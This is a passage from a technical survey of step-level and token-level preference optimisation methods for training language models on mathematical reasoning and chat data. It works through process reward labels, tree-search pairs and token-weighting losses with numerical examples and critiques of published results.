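More rollouts make this mistake more likely. With 64 rollouts, the chance that the faulty step counts as correct is 73%. Math-Shepherd reports such an effect in a comparison of hard labels with human labels on 160 steps from GSM8K. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts per step and became less accurate with more. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as rollouts increased, but reward models trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

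On hard problems the opposite mistake is common. If rollouts from a correct step reach the right answer only 5% of the time, all eight fail with probability 66%, and the step counts as wrong. Rollout labels therefore depend on both the step and the ability of the model that writes the completions.

More rollouts don't help when a wrong step leaves the answer unchanged. If the slip in step 4 had produced 27 instead of 30, steps 5 and 6 would have given the right answer, 3, because 27 and 15 leave the same remainder when divided by 12, and nearly every rollout would have succeeded. Zheng and colleagues found that this is common on difficult problems. Among solutions with right final answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

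For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team at Alibaba trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from several sources. The F1 score in the table combines a model's accuracy on ProcessBench solutions that contain errors with its accuracy on those that don't, and is high only if both accuracies are high. The last column shows accuracy on seven benchmarks when the reward model picks one of eight solutions to each problem.

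| Source of labels | Solutions | F1 on first errors | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The judge's labels were more useful for locating errors than rollout labels on the same solutions. Human labels were better still, even though they covered less than a third as much data and only MATH problems. The order reversed when the models chose among eight solutions, but those differences were small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2, higher than all four models. The Qwen team's explanation is that rollouts train a model to predict future success rather than to judge whether the current step is correct.

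The rollouts and the judge placed the error at the same step in only about 40% of solutions. Training on only those solutions worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels, so much of the discarded data was probably noise. The team also varied the number of successful rollouts a step needed to count as correct. Requiring only one worked best, and performance fell as the requirement rose. This makes sense if many correct steps seldom lead to a right answer. The team used the one-success rule and the agreement filter to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, whose 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.5.

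### Comparing steps in a search tree

Preference training needs to know only which of two steps is better, so it can do without a verdict of right or wrong on each. A tree search starts from the problem, samples several possible next steps and extends the promising ones. Steps that continue the same text are siblings. For each step $a$ after text $s$, the search keeps a running estimate $Q(s, a)$ of how well the solutions through it turn out. It decides where to explore next by moving down the tree, at each point taking the step with the highest value of

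$$Q(s, a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s, a)}$$

where $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours steps that the model considers likely but the search has seldom tried.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, use a search of this kind in their method, SVPO. A right final answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an unfinished solution 0, and a step's $Q$ is its average score over all visits. The search continues until a problem has four correct solutions or ten trees. The sibling with the higher $Q$ becomes the chosen step. Suppose five visits to one step gave 1, 1, −1, 0 and 0, and two visits to its sibling gave 1 and 0. Their $Q$ values are 0.2 and 0.5, so the sibling becomes the chosen step even though its average comes from fewer visits.

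In SVPO, unlike in Step-DPO, the rejected step can be correct. In the modular arithmetic problem, division might have a $Q$ of 0.9 and correct repeated addition a $Q$ of 0.5, perhaps because the model makes more mistakes later if it chooses addition. SVPO would then train the model to prefer division, although both steps are right. Two wrong steps can also form a pair if the model recovers from one more easily than from the other.

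In *CPL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) object that marking first errors leaves too many alternative lines of reasoning unexplored. Their method, critical plan step learning, searches over plans for which knowledge to apply or how to break a problem down. The model writes the full solution only as the last step. Wang and colleagues ran 200 simulations per problem on 5,000 problems and then 100 per problem on 15,000, for a total of 2.5 million. They pair two plan steps only if one has a value above zero and the other a value below zero, so two promising steps never form a pair.

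CPL assumes that the model learns most from the plan. CPL's final step would contain the whole calculation, including the slip in step 4. Wang and colleagues keep few pairs of final steps because too many made the model worse at reasoning outside mathematics.

Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO* (tree preference optimisation, unrelated to TDPO), train on a ranked list of ten solutions per problem instead of on pairs. When their loss compares two solutions, it multiplies the difference at each step by one plus the similarity in meaning between the two steps. If two steps were identical except that one had "15" where the other had "30", they would get nearly twice the weight of steps with nothing in common. This suits solutions that differ by a single slip, provided their steps line up.

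### Causing an error after a chosen step

*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) creates errors deliberately. Lu and colleagues take a solution with the right answer, cut it after a random step and let the model continue at a raised sampling temperature. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value makes unlikely tokens more common. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, the smaller probability rises to 0.12 at a temperature of 1.1 and to 0.17 at 1.4. Lu and colleagues start at 1.1 and add 0.05 with each step up to 1.4, because jumping suddenly to a high temperature can produce garbled text. They sample until a continuation reaches a wrong answer, then pair it with the rest of the original solution. The method needs no judge and no rollouts from every step.

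The two solutions are identical up to the cut, and the loss covers everything after it. The label shows only that something went wrong after that point. If the modular arithmetic solution is cut after step 2, the rejected text might contain a correct but reworded step 3, the error in step 4, and the valid inferences drawn from that error. Lu and colleagues mix these pairs with ordinary DPO pairs.

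The method assumes that a correct answer comes from correct steps. Lu and colleagues checked 87 solutions with correct answers by hand and found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. That is far fewer than in ProcessBench's MATH solutions, perhaps because Lu and colleagues' models mostly ran code to do the calculations. The method also assumes that errors made at a high temperature resemble ordinary ones. High-temperature errors involve less probable tokens, which makes the squeezing effect more likely. Mistakes that the model makes confidently become slightly rarer at a high temperature.

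Lu and colleagues also coloured tokens by implicit reward in two faulty solutions, one of which wrongly used 4 × (12 − 4) for "4 less than a dozen". The rewards from the model trained with Step-Controlled DPO identified the erroneous tokens, while those from the DPO-trained model did not. Two examples are too few to establish a general difference, but they add to the doubts about how well ordinary DPO locates errors in mathematics.

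### Mistakes that the model repairs

Lu and colleagues exclude solutions with words such as "error" or "apologies" from their chosen answers, which removes many solutions in which the model corrects itself. Reasoning models check and revise their work as a matter of course, so for them the first error may have little effect on the result. Suppose such a model makes the slip in step 4, notices it and then makes another mistake. The chances in the table are invented:

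| Text so far | Chance of a right answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.95 | – |
| The sum gives 30 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| "Wait, 12 · 210 is 2520, so it is 15" | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| "15 leaves remainder 5" | 0.10 | −0.85 |

A judge who stops at the first error marks "30" as the error. Step-DPO then cuts the solution there, so the later mistake that decided the outcome never enters the loss. Soft rollout labels would mark that later mistake instead.

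Which label is better depends on what the training is for. If only the final answer matters, the early slip adds little more than some extra text. If people will rely on the individual steps, the slip is still worth removing. Rollout labels also go out of date as the model learns, because an error that led an earlier version to a wrong answer may be harmless for a later one that usually corrects it. As *GPO* points out, benchmarks like ProcessBench test only whether a model can find the first error, so their accuracy figures don't measure how well it finds the step that mattered most.

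### Weighting every step

*Full-Step-DPO* trains on whole solutions but gives each step its own weight. A process reward model scores step $i$ with a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and the weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ in the chosen solution}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ in the rejected one}$$

Each step's gradient is multiplied by its weight, so high-scoring steps in the chosen solution and low-scoring steps in the rejected one have the most influence on training. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how uneven the weights are.

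The scores come from a form of rollout labelling that needs no extra completions. Every step gets the label of its solution's final answer, so each solution serves as a single rollout from all of its steps. By comparison, running eight rollouts per step on 32 six-step solutions would take 1,536 extra completions. A single label of this kind is unreliable. For example, steps 1 to 3 of the faulty modular arithmetic answer would all count as wrong. But similar openings also appear in solutions that succeed, and a reward model trained on many such openings can learn roughly how promising each one is.

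Suppose the reward model gives steps 1 to 3 of that answer a score of 0.6 each and steps 4 to 6 a score of 0.05 each:

| $\gamma$ | Weight of each of steps 1 to 3 | Weight of each of steps 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.313 |

With a large $\gamma$, the correct opening steps get little of the penalty, but steps 5 and 6 get as much as step 4 because each step's weight depends on its score, not on how much the step changed the score. Step-DPO is based on the assumption that the first error contains most of what the model needs to learn. Under Full-Step-DPO, the model is expected to learn from every step in proportion to how good or bad it looks, so the method can also penalise a second, unrelated error or a failure to correct the first.

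The paper describes the method as equivalent to ordinary DPO when $\gamma$ approaches zero, but this is only approximately true. The weights in each solution add up to one, so each step of a four-step solution gets twice the weight of each step in an eight-step one. As with SimPO's division by length, a shared opening therefore cancels only if the two solutions have the same number of steps.

### Using the size of the difference

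Step-DPO treats a pair the same way whether the rejected step was fatal or only slightly worse than the chosen one. Search trees supply a value for each step, and both CPL and SVPO use it in the loss. Let $u$ be the DPO margin between two sibling steps, and let $v$ be the value of the chosen step minus that of the rejected one. CPL's loss, called Step-APO (step-level advantage preference optimisation), is

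$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-APO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(u - v)\big]$$

The shared coefficient changes from $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$ to $\beta\,\sigma(v - u)$. If values run from −1 to 1, the factor after $\beta$ behaves like this:

| Loss | At $u = 0$ | At $u = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Step-APO, $v = 0.2$ | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Step-APO, $v = 1.6$ | 0.83 | 0.40 |

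Pairs with a large difference in value start with somewhat more weight and keep it for longer. The method therefore assumes that some errors matter more than others and that the search can measure how much more.

Wang and colleagues derive the Step-APO loss by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the rewards of single steps. But if only the final answer earns a reward, every earlier step has a reward of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two such steps would then have an equal chance of being preferred, yet the one with the higher value is always labelled as better. Step-APO is easier to justify as DPO with a larger target margin for more important pairs.

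SVPO adds a small output layer to the language model that learns to predict values. With $v_\phi$ for the predicted difference between the two steps and $k$ for a minimum gap, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(u) + \max(0,\, k - v_\phi) + \big(u - \mathrm{sg}(v_\phi)\big)^2$$

where sg is the stop-gradient, as in TDPO2. The first term is Step-DPO's loss, and the second trains the new layer to rank the steps correctly. The third pulls the margin towards the predicted difference, which gives training a natural stopping point. For $v_\phi = 0.5$, the forces on the margin balance at about 0.67, and for $v_\phi = 1.5$ at about 1.6. Step-DPO and Step-APO have no such point.

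### Steps that decide the outcome

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) scores each step by how much it changes the probability of reaching the right answer. The advantage of step $i$ is $A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$, where $Q_i$ is that probability at the end of step $i$. The aim is to make training emphasise critical steps, where the model cannot recover from a mistake.

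What counts as recoverable depends on who continues the solution. Setlur and colleagues assume the best of five attempts, so if one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $Q = 1 - (1 - p)^5$. Compare two errors that occur when $p$ is 0.60:

| Error | $p$ afterwards | Drop in $Q$, one attempt | Drop in $Q$, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often repaired | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Rarely repaired | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

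Allowing five attempts separates fatal errors from repairable ones more sharply. It also reduces the noise in the estimates, since most steps then have a $Q$ close to 1.

To build training pairs, Setlur and colleagues cut each wrong solution after the first step with the lowest estimated $Q$. A finished wrong solution has a $Q$ of zero, so the lowest estimate is zero and the cut comes after the first step from which every sampled attempt failed. This is much like the first step with a hard label of 0. The cut solution becomes the rejected answer, and the chosen answer is a complete correct solution to the same problem. The two normally open differently, so the correct steps before the error stay in the loss. On the earlier rough figures for the modular arithmetic answer, "30" would get 5.5% of the push, compared with 4.5% under DPO and 15% under Step-DPO.

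A fuller version of the method also looks for bad steps in solutions that reach the right answer, which Step-DPO never examines. Setlur and colleagues found some evidence that these steps matter. They took solutions with right answers, inserted steps that usually lead to wrong ones, and trained a model to imitate the result. It did worse than a model trained on the original solutions and often produced more steps of the same kind.

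They also prove an earlier version of GPO's theorem, which links DPO on pairs of single steps to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. That method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\; e^{A_i/\beta}\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a step that raises the chance of success by 0.1 has a weight of 1.22, and one that lowers it by 0.58 has a weight of 0.31. The theorem requires both steps in a pair to follow the same opening, so it doesn't directly cover the separately written answers in most of the experiments.

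GPO (guided pivotal optimisation) selects the step with the highest advantage, meaning the step that most raises the chance of success. The policy then writes new continuations from the end of that step, and a good and a bad continuation form a DPO pair. Because both share the selected step as part of their prefix, it cancels out of the loss, which depends only on the continuations. The theorem in *GPO* covers a variant that compares single steps, whereas these pairs contain everything up to the final answer.

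Suppose the chance of success in the modular arithmetic problem starts at 0.50, rises to 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60 over the first three steps, and drops to 0.02 after the fourth. The largest rise is at step 3, so GPO would restart just before the error at step 4, even though no one had located it. But the choice among the first three steps would be close to random, because GPO uses four rollouts per step and the standard error of each estimated rise would be about 0.35. GPO is based on the assumption that the best place to restart is just after a step that made success more likely. This doesn't require the solution to contain an identifiable error, so it also makes sense for solutions that fail through an omission or a long detour.

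Despite the noise, selecting the step seems to help. In a test on 500 MATH problems with the reinforcement learning method PPO, restarting from the selected steps gave 87.9% accuracy, compared with 79.9% from random steps. Fifty students also chose the most critical of four steps from each of five solutions. Between 44% and 88% picked GPO's step, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The other three options were random steps, so this result supports GPO's choices only against an easy alternative. Accuracy improved with more rollouts up to about 12 per step. With the usual four, preparing the data for preference training took about 1.8 times as long as without GPO.

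## Weighting tokens by estimated importance

Cutting an answer at a chosen step controls how much text a comparison covers, but every token in that text still gets the same coefficient. Token weighting keeps both answers whole and multiplies each token's term in the loss by that token's estimated importance. It doesn't need numbered steps, so researchers have applied it mostly to chat and safety data, where few answers contain a first error that a judge could identify.

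### The weighted loss

Let $\rho_t(y)$ be the log-ratio of the token at position $t$ in answer $y$, and let $c_t(y)$ be its token weight. The loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(u_c)$, with

$$u_c = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} c_t(y_w)\,\rho_t(y_w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} c_t(y_l)\,\rho_t(y_l)$$

DPO is the case where every weight is 1. *TGDPO* presents the loss in this general form and obtains length normalisation by setting each weight to one over the number of tokens in the answer.

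If the weights stay constant during an update, a token's coefficient is $\beta\,\sigma(-u_c)\,c_t$, so doubling a token's weight doubles the push on it. In the 120-token modular arithmetic answer, the wrong "30" gets roughly 4.8% of the downward push under DPO, based on the earlier estimates. A weight of 10 on that token and 1 on the others would raise its share to about 34%.

Weighting some tokens also affects the others, because all tokens share the factor $\sigma(-u_c)$. This factor shrinks as the margin widens, and heavily weighted tokens widen the margin fastest. If those tokens contain the error, the factor shrinks before training has done much harm to correct text. If they reflect only a choice of wording, training learns the wording, the factor shrinks, and training pushes less against the actual error than DPO would.

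A shared prefix cancels only if each of its tokens has the same weight in both answers, which several of the methods below don't guarantee.

### Normalising terms that no longer cancel

DPO's token-level derivation has a normalising term at every position, which enters through the value $V^*$. A token's true reward is its implicit reward plus $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$, so the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed with equal weights.

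With unequal weights, the intermediate values don't cancel. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and its value is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.6 after the first token and 0 at the end. With equal weights of 1, the differences between successive values add up to 0.5, whatever the middle value is. With weights of 1 and 2, they add up to $(0.5 - 0.6) + 2(0.6 - 0) = 1.1$. Another two-token answer to the same prompt, with a middle value of 0.3, gives 0.8. Comparing the two answers therefore leaves a difference of 0.3 that nobody can compute in practice.

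If a weight depends only on the text before the token, one can avoid this problem by building the weight into the strength of the KL penalty at that point. The values then cancel as before. D²PO, which makes weights shrink with position, works this way, and *TGDPO* notes that its derivation involves no normalising term. Most other methods use weights that depend on the token itself or on whether its answer was chosen, so they have to deal with what doesn't cancel in some other way.

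*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) follows TDPO's derivation and keeps the normalising terms as a weighted KL term. This term seems to matter little, since removing it lowered the share of safe replies in one test from 96.7% to 95.3%.

*TGDPO* uses a theorem to justify dropping the leftover. The leftover doesn't depend on the policy being trained, and $\sigma$ always increases, so for any one pair the same changes to the policy improve the loss with or without it. But training has to compromise between many pairs, and dropping the leftover changes how much each pair counts. If the rest of the margin is 0 and the leftover is 2, the factor $\sigma(-u_c)$ should be 0.12, but dropping the leftover makes it 0.5. The pair then counts about four times as much against the others as it should. The paper also uses the theorem to justify adding SimPO's fixed margin $\gamma$ and R-DPO's length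 penalty. SimPO and R-DPO include those constants to change what the model learns, so such constants can't be harmless in general.

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) acknowledge in *Se-DPO* that their loss is an approximation. They scale the weights in each answer to average 1, so that the leftover term can't grow merely because all the weights grow.

### Contrasting a good model with a bad one

TIS-DPO (token-level importance sampling DPO) starts from a hypothetical dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every point in an answer, so DPO could treat all tokens alike without harm. Liu and colleagues find the distribution closest to the real data that meets this condition, and show that the two differ at each token by a factor that is exponential in the token's reward. TIS-DPO corrects for this factor through importance sampling, which weights each token in the loss by a term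 of the same form.

The true reward of a token is unknown, so they estimate it with two models. One, $\pi^+$, leans towards good answers, and the other, $\pi^-$, towards bad ones. The weight is

$$c_t = e^{\mu\, d_t}, \qquad d_t = \mathrm{clamp}\big(\log \pi^+(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi^-(y_t \mid s_t);\; -0.5,\; 1.5\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, and clamp replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. The constant $\mu$ is 1 in chosen answers and −1 in rejected ones. Tokens that the good model favours therefore gain weight in chosen answers and lose it in rejected ones. The weights run from 0.61 to 4.48 in chosen answers and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones.

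The two models can be made in three ways. The one that takes the least compute gives a single model two opposite instructions, to be a harmless assistant or a harmful one. Another fine-tunes one copy of the model on the chosen answers and a second copy on the rejected answers. The third trains one copy with DPO and another with DPO with the chosen and rejected labels swapped.

For the modular arithmetic answer, suppose the good model gives "30" a probability of 0.1 and the bad model gives it 0.6. The log of their ratio is −1.79, which the clamp raises to −0.5, so the weight of "30" is 1.65. How much this helps depends on what else the two models disagree about. The table again counts only the rejected answer and uses the earlier values of $1 - p$:

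| What the two models distinguish | Weight of "30" | Share of the push on "30" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in DPO | 1 | 4.8% |
| Only "30", as bad | 1.65 | 7.7% |
| "30" and all the text after it, as bad | 1.65 | 6.8% |
| The plan of adding twelves, as bad, but not "30" | 1 | 4.2% |
| "30" as bad, every other token as clearly good | 1.65 | 27% |

Even a perfect detector that flags only "30" helps little, because the clamp limits how much weight a bad token can receive. Limits of −2 and 4 would let its weight rise to 6 and its share to 23%. Liu and colleagues tried those limits on safety data, and the proportion of safe replies was slightly lower than with the narrow limits (95.8% instead of 96.7%). With limits of −4 and 8, it fell to 91.8%. Wide limits give more weight to both accurate and noisy estimates, and in their data the harm from the noise exceeded the benefit from the accurate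 estimates.

Lai and colleagues' correct solution shares steps 1 to 3 with the faulty one. If the correct solution is the chosen answer, those steps no longer cancel. A shared token with an estimated reward of 0.5 has a weight of 1.65 in the chosen answer and 0.61 in the rejected one, so training raises its probability about as strongly as that of an ordinary chosen token. If the estimated reward is −0.5, training lowers the token's probability equally strongly. The preference label contains no information about shared text, so the training signal for these steps comes only from the two models used to estimate the rewards.

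The main test used LLaMA2-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset. The trained models answered harmful requests from two collections, and the Llama-Guard classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe. GPT-4 also compared their replies with the DPO model's on helpfulness and safety together.

| Source of the weights | Safe replies | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 74.4% | – |
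| Two opposite prompts | 75.9% | 49.4% |
| Two fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 66.7% |
| Two DPO models | 96.7% | 79.3% |

The prompt-based row is doubtful because eight of its ten scores in the full results, which also cover a second dataset, are identical to TDPO's, probably through a copying error. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, the prompt-based weights did slightly worse than DPO (80.1% safe replies against 81.2%). They did much better than DPO on answers the model had written itself (68.3% against 49.8%).

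The gains from the trained pairs of models are large, and extra computation doesn't explain them. TIS-DPO needs about three times as much computation as DPO, but three epochs of DPO reached only 79.8%. The gains also persisted when 20% of the labels were deliberately swapped, which lowered TIS-DPO's score by 3.5 points and DPO's by 9.2.

It is less clear whether the gains come from finding the right tokens. The clamp allows chosen tokens a much higher weight than rejected ones, so the method may shift training as a whole from penalising rejected tokens towards rewarding chosen ones. Dutulescu and colleagues got most of their improvement over DPO by shrinking every rejected token's term. In Liu and colleagues' plots, the weighted reward of chosen answers rises during training, whereas under DPO it falls. Either explanation would predict this. The equal-weight control (74.9%) set every weight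 to 1, so it removed both effects together. A better control would give every chosen token the average chosen weight and every rejected token the average rejected weight.

Another control used random weights, and the share of safe replies fell sharply to 21%. These weights are described as random numbers between −0.5 and 1.5. If that is accurate, a quarter of them were negative, which would reverse the direction of training at those tokens. Random weights did only slight damage when Dutulescu and colleagues used them.

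cDPO, a method from 2024 for mathematical reasoning, applies a similar contrast to wrong solutions. It is after critical tokens, meaning tokens whose replacement changes the outcome. On the invented figures used earlier, the model succeeds 60% of the time from the last equals sign in step 4, writes "30" with probability 0.4, and then succeeds only 2% of the time. Replacing "30" with something else the model might have written must therefore raise the chance to about 99%. Replacing "Therefore" with "So" would change nothing, and neither would replacing the final "6" help much, since "30" would still stand above it.

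Testing every token this way would take far too many rollouts. cDPO instead trains one model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, and uses the difference between their probabilities to weight each token in a rejected solution. The weights therefore reflect anything that distinguishes the two sets of solutions, including a habit such as repeated addition, even if it doesn't cause failure as the definition requires.

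### Rewards from a finished model or from prompts

TGDPO (token-level reward guidance for DPO) first trains an ordinary DPO model to completion, then starts a second training run with fixed token weights based on the first model's implicit rewards. If $\hat r_t$ is the first model's reward for a token, the token's weight is $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ in a chosen answer and $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ in a rejected one. A token with a negative reward therefore has a weight below 1 in a chosen answer and above 1 in a rejected one. The constant $\alpha$ must be small enough to keep the weights positive.

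In the cleanest comparison, *TGDPO* trained Llama 3.2 3B with $\alpha = 2$ and the same $\beta$ and learning rate as DPO. The win rate rose from 29.6% to 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 23.2% to 25.4% on Arena-Hard. The weights in this run were substantial. For example, a rejected token that the DPO model had made about seven times less likely would get a weight of 1.4.

The result for Llama 3 8B is harder to interpret. There the finished model's rewards used a $\beta$ of 0.01, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. By the published formula, a token would have to become nearly 500 million times less likely for its weight to change by 10%. Nearly every weight must have been close to 1, so the method should have behaved almost like DPO with the same $\beta$ of 0.1, which won 34.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. TGDPO won 43.9%. Either the code scales the rewards in a way that the formula leaves out, or something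 other than credit assignment produced the gain. (The best DPO run, with a $\beta$ of 0.01, reached 41.7%.)

TGDPO's scores hardly changed when the rewards came from a clearly weaker DPO model, at 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and an unchanged 34.3% on Arena-Hard. The paper presents this as robustness, but if better estimates of token importance don't lead to better results, the estimates may not be what determines TGDPO's performance.

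The source of the rewards did seem to matter in another experiment, which started from a model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. TGDPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.8% with rewards from DPO, against 9.9% for DPO, and 26.9% with rewards from SimPO, against 16.4% for SimPO. The two TGDPO runs also differed in $\beta$ and $\alpha$, so the rewards may not account for the whole difference between them.

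T-REG, the method of Zhou and colleagues, takes its rewards from a pair of rewriting prompts. If $q_t$ is the log of the ratio between a token's probabilities under the prompt for a better answer and the prompt for a worse one, its reward is $\hat r_t = \sigma(q_t) - 0.5$, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. T-REG leaves the DPO loss as it is and adds a separate term, so no normalising terms need to cancel:

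$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-REG}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathrm{sg}\big(\sigma(-u)\big)\, \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \sum_t \hat r_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here sg is again the stop-gradient, and $u$ is DPO's unweighted margin. The added term, which Zhou and colleagues call a regulariser, amounts to token weighting. Adding the two gradients gives each chosen token the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-u)(1 + \alpha \hat r_t)$ and each rejected token $\beta\,\sigma(-u)(1 - \alpha \hat r_t)$, exactly the weights of TGDPO. Zhou and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, so every weight stayed between 0.75 and 1.25.

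For so mild a change, the improvement is surprisingly large. The table gives T-REG's results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, along with variants that change one part of it:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0% | 35.9% |
| DPO plus imitation of the whole chosen answer | 46.0% | 32.7% |
| T-REG without the factor $\sigma(-u)$ | 48.0% | 35.1% |
| T-REG with rewards from a DPO model | 49.8% | 36.9% |
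| T-REG | 50.8% | 40.3% |

Rewarding the whole chosen answer didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come only from making chosen text more likely. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ makes the added term fade once the model has learned a pair. Without it, the term keeps pushing the same tokens for the rest of training. Prompted rewards clearly beat those from a DPO model on Arena-Hard, which has more coding and expert questions, but only slightly on AlpacaEval 2. With Gemma 2 9B, the gains over DPO were smaller, at 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 on Arena-Hard.

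### Weights that change during training

TIS-DPO, TGDPO and T-REG fix their token weights before training starts. Se-DPO (self-evolving token credit for DPO) recalculates them at every update, using the model being trained. Zhao and colleagues argue that fixed weights become outdated because the tokens with the largest implicit rewards change as the model learns.

The weighting method starts from a result about noisy estimates. Suppose each token's implicit reward is its true reward $r_t$ plus independent noise with variance $v_t$. The weights $c_t$ that minimise the noise in the weighted sum, while keeping the total signal $\sum_t c_t |r_t|$ fixed, are proportional to $|r_t| / v_t$. A token with a reward of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 should therefore get four times the weight of one with a reward of 0.4 and a variance of 0.08.

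Se-DPO uses the size of the current implicit reward in place of the true reward, and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution in place of the noise. Entropy is high where the reference model spreads probability across many tokens. In a trial run, it had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's implicit reward varied over the second half of training. Because the two quantities interact in complicated ways, Se-DPO uses a network with 65 parameters to turn them into a weight, and trains it along with the policy on the same preference loss. All the weights are 1 for the first 4% of training, because the implicit rewards are still close to zero. The procedure added 7% to the training time of a 3-billion-parameter model.

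The derivation doesn't justify the loss, though the loss may still work well. Zhao and colleagues describe a large weight as a looser KL penalty at that token, which lets the policy move further there. But if the penalty at a token has strength $\beta_t$, their formula makes the reward there $\beta_t$ times the log-ratio, plus a normalising term. The weight relative to DPO should then be $\beta_t / \beta$, whereas they use $\beta / \beta_t$.

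Several features of Se-DPO could keep it from concentrating the penalty on the slip in step 4. The model was unsure at that point, so dividing by its high entropy lowers the weight of "30". The network also receives only the size of the implicit reward, not its sign. If training has made a correct token in a rejected answer more likely, Se-DPO can penalise that token heavily, whereas TGDPO would reduce the penalty. Because the network learns from the preference loss, it can also lower that loss by moving weight to tokens that already separate the two answers, which would favour whichever cue the policy learned first.

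The results on Llama 3 8B are mixed. Two reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, selected the best and worst of five answers to make the training pairs. The fixed-weights column is a control in which Se-DPO calculates the weights only once, at the end of the opening phase.

| Training pairs and benchmark | DPO | Fixed weights | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 41.7% | 42.3% | 47.2% |
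| PairRM, Arena-Hard win rate | 30.4% | 31.2% | 42.6% |
| PairRM, MT-Bench score out of 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 40.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| ArmoRM, Arena-Hard win rate | 36.2% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| ArmoRM, MT-Bench score out of 10 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

Fixed weights barely beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 42% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a lead of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. The DPO scores also match those in *TGDPO* to the last decimal and probably come from there. If so, the comparison is between runs by different teams.

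Zhao and colleagues conclude that weights must be updated as the model changes. But the control's weights were frozen after only 4% of training, when the implicit rewards had hardly begun to form, so they may have been poor from the start as well as out of date later. Weights taken from a fully trained Se-DPO model and then frozen would test the claim better. TGDPO, which uses fixed weights, comes fairly close to that design. It reached 43.9% and 34.3% on the PairRM data, between the control and Se-DPO.

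Longer answers do not fully explain the large gains. On the ArmoRM data, Se-DPO's answers averaged 2,215 in length against DPO's 1,837 (the paper doesn't say whether these are characters or tokens), but the length-corrected win rate still rose from 38.2% to 47.4%. On smaller models, where Se-DPO trained only a small set of added parameters, it beat DPO by 3 to 6 points on both benchmarks and did about as well as TGDPO.

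The MT-Bench score fell substantially, from 8.2 to 6.9. Zhao and colleagues break down the score by category only for the PairRM model, which scored between 9.4 and 9.6 for writing, role play, science and humanities, but 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics. Without a breakdown for DPO, and with only ten questions per category, we can't tell how much each category contributed to the fall. But DPO's average of 8.0 leaves little room for a fall in the categories where Se-DPO scored above 9. Most of the loss was probably in reasoning, coding and mathematics, where a single wrong token does the most harm.

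### Masks, matching and position

Some methods learn the weights by minimising the training loss, without a separate estimate of reward. SparsePO learns two masks, one that multiplies each token's log-ratio and another that multiplies a KL term like TDPO's. Tutunov and colleagues show that SparsePO and TIS-DPO, like TDPO, are DPO with a different reference distribution. A learned mask can switch off tokens that don't help to distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, but those tokens may still be important, for example if they are part of a correct step that both answers contain.

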